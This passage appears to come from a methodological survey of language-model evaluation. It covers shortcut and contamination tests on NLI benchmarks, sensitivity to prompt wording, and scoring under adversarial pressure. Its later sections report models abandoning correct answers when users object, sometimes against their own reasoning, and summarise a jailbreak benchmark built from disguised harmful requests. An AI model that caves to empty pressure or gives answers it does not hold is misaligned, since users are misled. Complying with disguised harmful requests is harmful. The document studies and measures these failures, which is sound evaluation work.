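Most robustness tests change the input in ways that should leave the answer intact, so a smaller drop in accuracy is better. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead remove information needed to answer. They delete all the words of one type, such as nouns, or shuffle the word order, and measure how much accuracy remains. If a reader could no longer tell the answer but the model still gets it right, the model must be using something other than the intended inference, perhaps a shortcut, a memorized item or prior knowledge of the answer.

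For example, removing the nouns from the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "The dogs never left the kennel" leaves "Two are running through a" and "The never left the". Nobody could work out the relation from these fragments, but a model that associates "never" with contradiction will still give the right label. Some of the remaining accuracy is legitimate, though. If the hypothesis is "The pets are sitting on a couch", the fragments still contain "running" and "sitting", which suggest a contradiction to a person too. In earlier experiments of this kind, people considered many of these items, but not all, difficult or impossible to label.

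To compare models with different starting points, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate the retained share, the percentage of above-chance performance that survives the change:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

where $c$ is chance accuracy. An $R$ of 100 means no loss and 0 means a fall to chance. On MNLI, Qwen3.8-27B scores 88.9% on the original items, and removing the nouns lowers its centred accuracy by 20.4 points, to about 68.5%. With chance at 33.3%,

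$$R = 100 \times \frac{68.5 - 33.3}{88.9 - 33.3} = 63$$

Raw accuracy falls by 25.9 points, which would give an $R$ of only 53. The correction matters even more for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose retained share is 22% when computed from raw accuracy and 49% when computed from centred accuracy.

### Results from November 2026

The ANLI figures below are averages over the three rounds. All the models except Grok 4.7 answered directly, without reasoning first.

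| Model | MNLI, clean accuracy | MNLI, retained without nouns | ANLI, clean accuracy | ANLI, retained without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained on the task) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
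| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (with reasoning) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

(Retained shares use raw accuracy for RoBERTa, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, and centred accuracy for the rest.)

When nouns are removed, the models that answer directly keep 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Since the models are the same, this difference must come mainly from the datasets. Model size has little effect on the share kept. OLMo 3 32B beats the 7B version by 10 points on clean ANLI items, but the two keep nearly the same share on MNLI. Shuffling all the words has a similar effect to removing nouns, with the four open-weight models keeping 32% to 52% on MNLI and 2% to 18% on ANLI.

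Other deletions also have the effects one would expect. Removing words such as "the" and "a" barely lowers performance on either dataset. Removing numbers leaves 96% to 98% of performance on MNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI, which has many items about dates and ages.

Grok 4.7 has the highest ANLI score, but the researchers tested it on only the first 400 items of each task, so its 2.7-point lead over Qwen3.8-27B could be due to chance. It is also the only model that keeps a similar share on both datasets. Reasoning may make a model less dependent on MNLI's cues, but one model on a small sample is weak evidence, and Grok 4.7 doesn't provide the answer scores needed to correct for a preferred label. Running one model with and without reasoning would be a better test, and would also show how much the other ANLI scores underestimate what these models can do when they reason.

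Several of the large models score far lower on MNLI than RoBERTa, which learned MNLI's labelling conventions in training. Those conventions probably explain more of the gap than inference ability does, because the large models all score at least 98% on the new items in MNLI's style described below.

### Have the models seen the test?

MNLI is old and widely copied, so models might keep their accuracy on damaged items because they have memorized the originals. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) describe training on a benchmark's test items as the worst kind of contamination and argue that researchers need to measure contamination separately for each benchmark.

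There are good reasons to suspect that models have seen these benchmarks in training. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a large public collection of training text, reports that the collection contains entire datasets from GLUE. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) cites two studies that found heavy overlap between ANLI and training data but argued that the labels had not leaked. It is hard to be sure of that, because the ANLI test sets can be downloaded from Hugging Face with each label and the writer's reason for it.

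Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried three checks, each with its own complication:

- **Guessing a hidden word.** They hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. On tasks with two texts it was right 43% to 70% of the time, but mostly because the word also appeared in the other text. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, this fell to 23% to 35%, with ANLI about as easy as MNLI.
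- **Familiarity of rare words.** If a model finds even the least likely words in a text unsurprising, it may have seen the text before. OLMo 3 32B found ANLI's first two rounds the most familiar, which probably reflects their Wikipedia premises.
- **Exact matches.** They searched the public pre-training data of OLMo 2, the previous version, for runs of 13 words from each item. They found 72% of ANLI's round 1 premises and 21% of MNLI's, but only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses in either dataset.

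A tester who searches for whole items can easily misread such matches. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) reports that 99.1% of ANLI's round 1 items overlapped with its model's training data, mostly because of the premises. That leaves about nine clean items out of 1,000, too few for a comparison. Madaan and colleagues had the same problem with ANLI. On MNLI and SNLI, however, they found no sign that overlap had raised the scores of two models they trained. Searching for the hypothesis works better, since it was newly written for the dataset.

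If memory explained the results, the deletions should have less effect on items whose premises were in the training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 80 comparisons to test this, and seven showed differences larger than their margins of error, some in each direction. Chance would produce about four, and seven or more would occur roughly one time in ten if the comparisons were independent. So there is no evidence that exposure to the source text helped.

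The search missed one likely source of benchmark data in OLMo 3's training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 5% of the selected data used in the model's second stage of training came from FLAN, a collection of existing datasets rewritten as instructions. According to *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024), FLAN includes ANLI and all five of the GLUE tasks that AdvGLUE uses. The developers removed text that overlapped with benchmarks in their own evaluation suite, as they had for the same FLAN data in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), but this doesn't protect benchmarks outside the suite. OLMo 3 may therefore have been trained on examples from NLI training sets, even if it was never trained on the test items. That could explain why the two OLMo models keep almost as much of their performance on MNLI as RoBERTa does, since all three may have learned the dataset's shortcuts from its training data.

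Other developers' checks have similar gaps. The *K2-Horizon* team scanned its training data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches for only the 18 on which it reports results. *K2-Horizon* (2026) also acknowledges that the method can't find paraphrased or translated items. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough method, in which a language model judges whether similar-looking text derives from a test question. This method found matches in the later-stage training data for 22 of 30 benchmarks. A developer's general claim to have removed contamination is therefore of little use to someone testing on ANLI unless the developer lists ANLI among the benchmarks covered.

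### New items that no model has seen

The best evidence against memorisation comes from 368 new NLI items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took most of the premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two models outside the study, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote some hypotheses following MNLI's instructions and examples, and others under instructions to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept those on which the labels matched. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid known cues, and 52 pairs made from different versions of the same Wikipedia sentence.

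| Result | MNLI style | Without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a simple classifier that sees only the hypothesis | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| Clean accuracy of the eight language models | 98.2–100% | 93.2–98.0% |
| Retained without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Retained with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Shortcuts offer a good explanation for two results that memorisation does not explain. When nouns are removed, all eight models keep more of their performance on the MNLI-style items, which none of them can have memorised. When only nouns and verbs remain, all seven models tested keep less of their performance on those items. This second change removes words such as "not" and "never", which carry many of MNLI's cues.

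Most of the new items have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The hypotheses without cues are also longer, so they may keep more useful content when reduced to nouns and verbs, which could explain part of the reversal. The MNLI-style items may exaggerate the effect because they contain stronger cues than MNLI itself, where the simple classifier gets 54.3%.

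A model can also retain a high share of its performance because it already knows the answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five of the models on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages. On a measure unaffected by a preference for "yes", the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on the yes/no questions when the passages were removed. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models were probably answering from what they knew about biology. Such a test is a poor measure of how well a model reads evidence.

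### A checking procedure

1. Choose the prompt, any solved examples and the reasoning setting before looking at test results, and record the model's exact version. For AdvGLUE, download the full test set from the benchmark's own website, since Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Adversarial GLUE* lists only the small development sets.
2. Run the unaltered items with the same prompt. If the model does badly on ordinary SST-2 sentences, fix the prompt before testing any attacks. ANLI has no unaltered items, so use MNLI to check that the model understands the task.
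3. Save the full replies and read about 50 of them. Count refusals, cut-off reasoning and replies with no clear label separately from wrong answers.
4. Count how often the model gives each label, and compare its accuracy with that of a program that always gives the most common one. If one label dominates and answer scores are available, calculate centred accuracy too.
5. Remove the premises, then separately the nouns, and calculate the retained share each time. If it is high, find out whether the cause is cues in the hypotheses or knowledge that the model already has before treating the clean score as evidence of inference.
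6. Check whether the developer names the benchmark among those it removed from the training data. If that data is public, search it for the hypotheses and for copies of the whole dataset.
7. Write new items in the same format and have at least two people label each one. With 150 items and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about six points, enough to notice if a model does much worse on new items than on the public ones. A gap may also mean that the new items are harder, so have people answer a sample of both.
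8. Report the number of errors and the number of items along with each percentage, and state whether an "attack success rate" leaves out the items that the model got wrong before the attack.

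## Testing sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

Two testers running the same model on the same items can get different scores because they wrote different instructions. One might ask, "Is this review positive or negative?" and the other, "Classify the sentiment of the text below." If the model calls a hotel review positive after the first instruction and negative after the second, one of its answers is wrong, but a tester who used only one instruction won't know that the answer depends on the wording.

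The tester runs every item under several wordings and compares the answers item by item. The tester can reword the instruction shared by all items or the item itself, for example by paraphrasing a question. Either way, the tester has to check that the correct answer stays the same and that the scoring program can read the replies to every version. The tester should also run the original prompt more than once, because some models answer identical prompts differently.

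Average scores can hide changes in individual answers. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions before and after changing the labels of the options. It got 39 right each time, but 11 of its answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers, so the new labels probably caused some of the 11 changes but not all.

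### Earlier work

PromptRobust, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests models on prompts altered by adversarial attacks. It measures the share of the original score that an attack removes, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% drop.

FormatSpread, by Sclar and colleagues, varies only the format of a prompt, such as its capitals, spaces and separators. It showed that scores can change a great deal even without an adversary. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite swings of up to 76 percentage points from that work, though the largest swing is a poor guide to the typical one. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between versions of the same instruction. They called for multi-prompt evaluation, in which each model is tested on a set of prompts and results are reported for the whole set.

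### What Brittlebench changes

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete recent test. It applied 15 kinds of change, in four families, to eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). It tested six open-weight Llama and Qwen models, Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

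The table shows how many percentage points four of the models lost on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most damaging change in its family.

| Family | Changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, missing words such as "the" and "of", extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.49 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 9.42 |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end | 1.87 | 0.77 | 5.41 | 21.61 |
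| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory paraphrase | 1.56 | 4.75 | 0.83 | 14.78 |
| Paraphrasing | Different words, different sentence structure, or free rewording | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | | **2.58** | **5.13** | **3.57** | **11.45** |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by at least six points. But the default settings put typos in about half the words, and the change that lowered Claude's score most inserts up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten. Few users write like that, so these drops are probably larger than ordinary carelessness would cause.

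Ten of the 15 changes each lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, including some that hardly affected other models. Putting spaces around punctuation, for example, lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points and Claude's by 0.2. GPT-5 may be this sensitive, but a difference in how the original and altered tests were run or scored could also lower so many results by a similar amount.

On HumanEval, word-level changes to the prompt reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often copied the broken words into its programs, producing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which can't run. Its logic may still have been correct, so the drop is weak evidence that the changes damaged its reasoning.

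A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Unlike some attacks on leaderboards, these changes were not designed to favour one model. However, even a swap between two neighbouring models counts as an altered ranking, and one such swap gives a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Some changes disturbed the ranking much more than others. Without solved examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for added new lines.

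### Did the meaning stay the same?

Romanou and colleagues count a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to find it. They had GPT-5 judge 2,400 items altered by the four riskiest changes: typos, missing words, split words and merged words. GPT-5 found that five items had lost information, so the reported preservation rate is 99.8%.

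Three experts who judged a smaller sample were less sure. They agreed on 89% of cases, so in at least one case in ten an expert thought the change had removed something important. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 94% of cases. Since it almost never reported a problem, most of the other 6% are probably cases where the experts saw one. That 6% is close to the size of the word-level drops. A model can often answer correctly despite some missing information, so faulty items are unlikely to explain the whole drop, but the 99.8% figure looks too high.

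The paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, seem safer. About 98% of the experts' ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

A model's answers can differ in correctness because some items are harder than others or because the wording of the same item matters. *Brittlebench* separates the two. Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings under which the model answers item $i$ correctly, and $\bar{p}$ the average of $p_i$ over all items. If each answer scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the variance within item $i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, or $p_i - p_i^2$. Averaging over items gives the part due to wording:

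$$V_{\text{wording}} = \bar{p} - \overline{p^2}$$

where $\overline{p^2}$ is the average of $p_i^2$. The part due to differences between items is the variance of the $p_i$ themselves:

$$V_{\text{item}} = \overline{p^2} - \bar{p}^2$$

When the two are added, $\overline{p^2}$ cancels out and leaves $\bar{p} - \bar{p}^2$, or $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, which is the total variance of all the scores. Brittleness is the share of this total that comes from wording:

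$$\text{brittleness} = \frac{V_{\text{wording}}}{V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{wording}}}$$

Suppose a model answers four items correctly in 100%, 100%, 0% and 50% of wordings. The average accuracy is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only the fourth item's correctness depends on the wording. Its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages to 0.0625 over the four items. Brittleness is therefore 0.0625 / 0.234 = 27%.

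For a model tested on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues added up the variance due to wording on each benchmark and divided it by the sum of the total variances. Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. For MMLU and GPQA, it accounted for over half.

A higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a model is less stable. If the model in the example learns to answer the third item correctly under every wording, the total variance falls to 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.109. The wording part is still 0.0625, so brittleness rises from 27% to 57%, even though the model has improved and its answers are no less consistent. Testers should therefore report $V_{\text{wording}}$ as well as the percentage.

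### What inflates the estimates

*Brittlebench* ran each item only once under each wording. In the example, the model may get the fourth item right half the time because half of the wordings lead to a wrong answer, or because its answer varies randomly from run to run. The measured brittleness is the same in either case. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their estimate as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

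Randomness can account for a substantial part of the changes in a model's answers. Satla and Nagaraj tested ten model versions on 50 questions each, with the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at zero. Changing the order of the options changed 113 of the 500 answers, and repeating the original prompt changed 26.

Taking the worst change in each family also exaggerates the drop, as picking the worst of many slices does. Word-level changes are especially prone to this because that family has six changes and each of the others has only three. If every change in a family counts equally, the average drop falls from 2.58 points to 1.05 for Claude and from 5.13 to 3.71 for GPT-5.

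### Does the problem disappear as models improve?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models largely become robust as they get better at a task. In their view, a model that has mastered a task will answer consistently however the question is presented, so researchers may not need to put as much effort into measuring robustness separately.

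One study tested nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets. Each item had 24 versions, one for every combination of two paraphrases, two numbers of solved examples, three levels of random noise and two temperatures. An item counted as consistent only if the model gave the same answer to all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDb film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and consistent on 81% to 94% of items.

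This is more than chance would produce if every item were equally difficult. In that case, a model with 96% accuracy on each version would get all 24 versions of an item right only 38% of the time (0.96²⁴). But items differ in difficulty, so beating this baseline shows mainly that errors are concentrated on certain items. For example, a model that always gets the same four out of 100 reviews wrong has 96% accuracy and perfect consistency.

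The 92.4% also comes from combining easy and hard datasets, with average accuracy ranging from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDb, so it is much weaker evidence that two models with the same accuracy on one task will be equally consistent. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss differed by only about one point in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%.

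*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) compares models more directly. It takes 43 mathematical statements that every model in the study correctly judged true in the original wording, and tests whether any of about six equivalent rewordings changes the answer to "false". DeepSeek V3 changed its answer on two of the 43 statements and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 18. More accurate models generally changed their answers less often, which partly supports Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, but judging the original wording correctly did not guarantee consistency.

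Random variation doesn't explain these changes either. When Thomas and Thomas ran each wording eight times, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on 37.5% of the statements it knew. The change was systematic for 35.4% of the statements, meaning that at least one rewording made the model wrong in six or more of the eight runs.

### How much is due to scoring?

Another objection is that the scoring program marks correct answers wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. On ARC, the accuracy of the open-weight model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% when the program compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. When another language model judged Gemma 2's full replies instead, the standard deviation of accuracy between prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5.

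A language model isn't always needed as a judge. For a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave almost the same stability as a language model judge. Either way, the scoring should accept a correct answer in any reasonable form. *Brittlebench* asks for the answer inside a tag and extracts only what the tag contains, so it may reject correct answers that are formatted differently.

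Two results suggest that it does, at least for some open-weight models. When the prompt included solved examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Random guessing would score higher, since most of these questions have four or five options, so the model probably gave many answers in the wrong format or none at all. Qwen3-32B scored only 65.1% on *unaltered* GSM8K problems, whereas Faghih and colleagues report 94.2% for the same model.

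For similar reasons, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) excludes a change in output format from its main measure of prompt sensitivity. On ARC, that change affected how the scoring program worked, which is not robustness in the ordinary sense. A company whose software has to read the model's output should still count format-related failures, but separately from wrong answers.

Better scoring doesn't remove all the variation. In the study by Hua and colleagues, people checked answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 prompts. The answer was right under some prompts and wrong under others for 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those from GPQA. Hua and colleagues conclude that the prompt has minimal effect on correctness. The average scores support this, but for a user who asks one of those questions once, the wording can determine whether the answer is right.

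Faghih and colleagues found the same contrast in 13 models that gave free-form answers. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but for some models and datasets, answers to up to 47% of questions received conflicting grades across paraphrases.

Faulty paraphrases may explain part of the drop in accuracy. On GSM8K, all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 percentage points, although their original accuracy ranged from 63% to 95%. Losses this similar could occur if about one paraphrase in 20 had changed or obscured the problem. People who checked a sample agreed that the paraphrase was equivalent to the original in 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the dataset, so that error rate is possible.

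Thomas and Thomas had more serious trouble with one type of paraphrase, for which seven of the 15 examples they checked were wrong. A typical mistake would turn "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even", which is true, into "a number is divisible by 4 exactly when it is even", which is false. They find such errors by looking for rewordings that most models get wrong after getting the original right. This takes little effort, but it also flags correct rewordings that mislead most models, so a person should check each flagged rewording before removing it.

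### What would settle the dispute

To find out why rewording a prompt changes a model's answers, researchers could start with questions the model reliably gets right in their original wording. They would check every paraphrase, have the model answer each version several times, and accept any clear answer regardless of format. If the main problem is scoring, most of the apparent changes should disappear when the same replies are rescored this way. If sensitivity fades with mastery, the remaining changes should become rare as models improve on the task, and equally accurate models should be about equally consistent. If sensitivity is a separate weakness, equally accurate models should still differ greatly in consistency.

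*FormInv* comes closest to this design, but it covers only true-or-false mathematics. Its results for reasoning models are mixed. At least one rewording changed a correct answer on 18.4% of statements for DeepSeek R1 and 10.0% for o4-mini. Each model was tested once per wording. On a harder set of theorems, however, these two were the most consistent of the nine models.

*Brittlebench* doesn't show how its commercial models behave with full reasoning. It ran GPT-5 at the minimal reasoning setting. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss under three word-level changes by only 0.41 points, from 2.79 to 2.38, but step-by-step prompting is not the same as using a model's built-in reasoning mode.

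Studies that did use full reasoning give more support to the idea that sensitivity fades. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school entrance exam with three different instructions: a plain question, a detailed method with an expert persona, and an order to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%.

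GPT-5 made errors on 1.2% of questions under the first instruction and 1.4% under the second, so at most 2.6% of its answers can have switched between right and wrong. One of the small models also had stable averages (56.7%, 57.9% and 56.6%), but at that accuracy many answers could have changed in both directions with little effect on the average. Ku reworded only the instructions, so these results don't measure sensitivity to the wording of the questions.

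*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests GPT-5.4 on two versions of each question. The second version rewords some of the statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and puts all the statements in a different order. On questions with 4 to 1,024 names, the model gave the same answer to both versions 79.2% of the time without reasoning, 96.0% with low reasoning effort and 99.4% with high effort. Accuracy rose along with consistency, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would predict.

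With 2,048 names, however, accuracy at high effort was 94.0% on the original version and 65.0% on the reworded one. The researchers also changed other features of the presentation at this size, so length may not be the only cause. Still, a strong reasoning model can be almost unaffected by rewording on problems well within its ability but sensitive to it on harder ones. Testers can't assume that a good result on an easy benchmark will carry over to harder work.

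### How many wordings to use and what to report

About a dozen wordings are usually enough to estimate average accuracy. On ARC, Hua and colleagues got much the same variation and rankings from 12 prompts as from more than 100. The variance formula helps to explain why. With $N$ items and $J$ wordings of each, the standard error (the typical random error in the average) is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{wording}}/J}{N}}$$

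if the effects of wording vary independently from item to item. With 500 items and the variances from the four-item example, the standard error is 2.2 points for one wording, 1.9 for 12 and still 1.9 for 100. Doubling the number of items to 1,000, with 12 wordings, would reduce it to 1.3. Once a test has a dozen wordings, more items are therefore a better use of the budget. The exception is a search for the worst case, since each new wording may turn out to be worse than all the others.

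The number of repeats needed depends on how random the model's answers are. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) suggests running 100 items ten times each, then calculating the average variance within an item and the variance between the items' average scores. The within-item variance, divided by the number of repeats, should be much smaller than the between-item variance. If the within-item variance is 0.05 and the between-item variance is 0.15, five repeats reduce the former to 0.01, which is probably enough. Small tests need more repeats. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) recommends at least ten runs for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems.

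Testing 500 items with 12 wordings, and running each wording three times, takes 18,000 prompts. Running the original wording three times and the other 11 once reduces this to 7,000, and still shows how many answers change when the prompt stays the same.

All runs should take place on the same day if possible, because some companies add the current date to a hidden instruction. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on GPQA, with reasoning turned off, varied by up to 4% over one week in December 2025.

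The report should give the accuracy on the original prompt, the average accuracy across all wordings, the result for each type of change, and the worst result. It should also count the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and give the same counts for repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. It should include the exact wordings and explain how people checked the paraphrases.

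Faghih and colleagues add two figures, the share of items that a model gets right under *every* wording and the share it gets right under at least one. In the four-item example, these are 50% and 75%, while average accuracy is 62.5%. The first share matters most where a wrong answer would have serious consequences. It can only fall or stay the same as the tester adds wordings, so models can be compared on it only if they were all tested with the same wordings.

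## Scoring free-text answers under adversarial pressure

A short program can score a label but not a conversation, because a model may give the right answer, abandon it after the user objects twice and return to it later, or it may follow a dangerous request only in part. The tester has to decide what counts as a failure, who judges the replies and how many attempts the adversary gets. These choices can change the measured failure rate by tens of percentage points.

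### When a user disputes a correct answer

Some models give up a correct answer as soon as a user doubts it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten models changed 46% of their answers on average when asked "Are you sure?"

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested whether reasoning models are steadier by giving nine of them 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model's first answer was right, it received eight objections in random order. Some expressed doubt or annoyance, others appealed to experts or majority opinion, and two named a wrong answer, but none offered evidence. In this table, a flip is a change from the right answer to a wrong one.

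| Model | First answers right | Follow-up answers right | Questions with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 5.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.7% | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Grok 3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 6.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 78.1% | 91.3% | – |
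| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 40.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 52.3% |

(The last two columns cover only questions that the model first answered correctly.)

Eight of the nine were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o on a measure that gives early follow-ups more weight. The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the best first answers. GPT-4o is also an older model, so the comparison can't show that reasoning made the difference.

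Most models score higher on follow-up answers than on first answers. Li and colleagues suggest that some used the extra rounds to correct their mistakes, but the test can't show this because the researchers challenged only correct answers. Multiplying the two scores gives a fairer comparison, since the product is the average share of all 700 questions that a model answered correctly during the dispute. Claude 4.5 started with more correct answers than GPT-5.1 but kept a smaller share of them, so both averaged about 82% (0.949 × 0.863 for Claude and 0.826 × 0.989 for GPT-5.1).

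The definition of failure matters just as much. Claude 4.5 flipped at least once on 52% of the questions it had first got right. But it often went back to the right answer, so only 14% of its follow-up answers were wrong. Between 12% and 26% of its conversations ended on a wrong answer. (The published categories don't show how 94 of them ended.)

Li and colleagues attribute half of all failures to "self-doubt" and "social conformity", but they assigned these labels by type of objection, and the two labels cover five of the eight objections. Excluding another label that overlaps with the others, these two account for 61% of flips, close to the 62.5% expected if all eight objections worked equally well. Some models do have a particular weakness. For example, one objection, which suggested a wrong answer, caused 44 of Grok 4.1's 92 flips.

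A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on this test. *FIGS* (2026) makes this criticism of a similar benchmark, SYCON Bench, which counts both resisting empty pressure and ignoring a valid reason as "no flip". Testers should therefore include conversations in which the model is wrong and the user explains why. Expressing doubt without giving a reason isn't enough, since *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges make correct answers wrong but don't fix wrong ones.

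Testers should also exclude lucky guesses. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) does this by counting only questions that a model still answers correctly after the options are reordered.

### When the reasoning holds but the answer changes

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) ran similar disputes with Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning a tester can switch on or off. They used the same 700 questions and a set from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam benchmark. Another run of Qwen3-32B, given the reasoning but not the question or the correct answer, recorded which option the reasoning settled on.

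| Questions | Reasoning | Questions with a flip | Reasoning still correct at the first flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | On | 12.0% | 50.7% of 67 flips |
| Original set | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% of 179 flips |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 50.0% of 40 flips |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% of 82 flips |

Reasoning more than halved the flip rate. Since the model is the same in both conditions, this is better evidence than the comparison with GPT-4o that reasoning helps.

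But in about half of the remaining flips, the model reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave a wrong one. In one conversation about where tonsil tissue is found, the user asked "Are you sure?" The model confirmed option C in its reasoning but replied D.

GPT-4o served as a second judge on 100 such cases. It picked the same option as the first judge in 86 and found no clear conclusion in 13, so some of the reasoning was undecided. Evidence from other models is limited, with only 9 to 21 flips for each model and question set.

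In 84% of these cases, the correct letter was still the most probable just before the model wrote its answer. Li and colleagues conclude that something overrides the reasoning at the last moment. Chance may explain part of this, because a model that gives the right letter a 95% probability will sometimes write another one, and the study selects only the cases where that happened. Repeating each reply several times would show how many of the flips are systematic.

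The final answer should decide the score, because users act on it. The reasoning can help a developer find a fault but is less useful for fixing it. When Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answers to match its reasoning, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on the original set and 1.7 on MMLU-Pro. They think accuracy fell because the reasoning also mentioned the user's wrong option.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

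In a jailbreak test, the user disguises a request that the model should refuse, and a harmful reply counts as a failure. MLCommons, the consortium that took over Dynabench, published version 0.5 of a draft jailbreak benchmark in October 2025.

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security* (a different Goel from Robustness Gym's), sent 1,200 requests in 12 categories of harm to 39 open-weight models. They sent each request in plain form and then as altered by each of a set of undisclosed attack methods. A language model acting as judge decided whether each reply broke the safety rules. The main result is the resilience gap:

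$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe rate on plain requests} - \text{safe rate on disguised requests}$$

The average safe rate fell by about 19.8 points, from 79.89% to 60.07%, and every model's score fell. On a five-step scale, 29 models dropped one grade and six dropped two. The drop in safe rate ranged from 6.4 points for sexual content to 25.7 for hate. Sexual content also had the lowest safe rate on plain requests, 59.3%, so it had less room to fall.

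A drop in score means little without the starting score. A model that falls from 50% to 45% has a smaller drop than one that falls from 98% to 85%, but it is far less safe.

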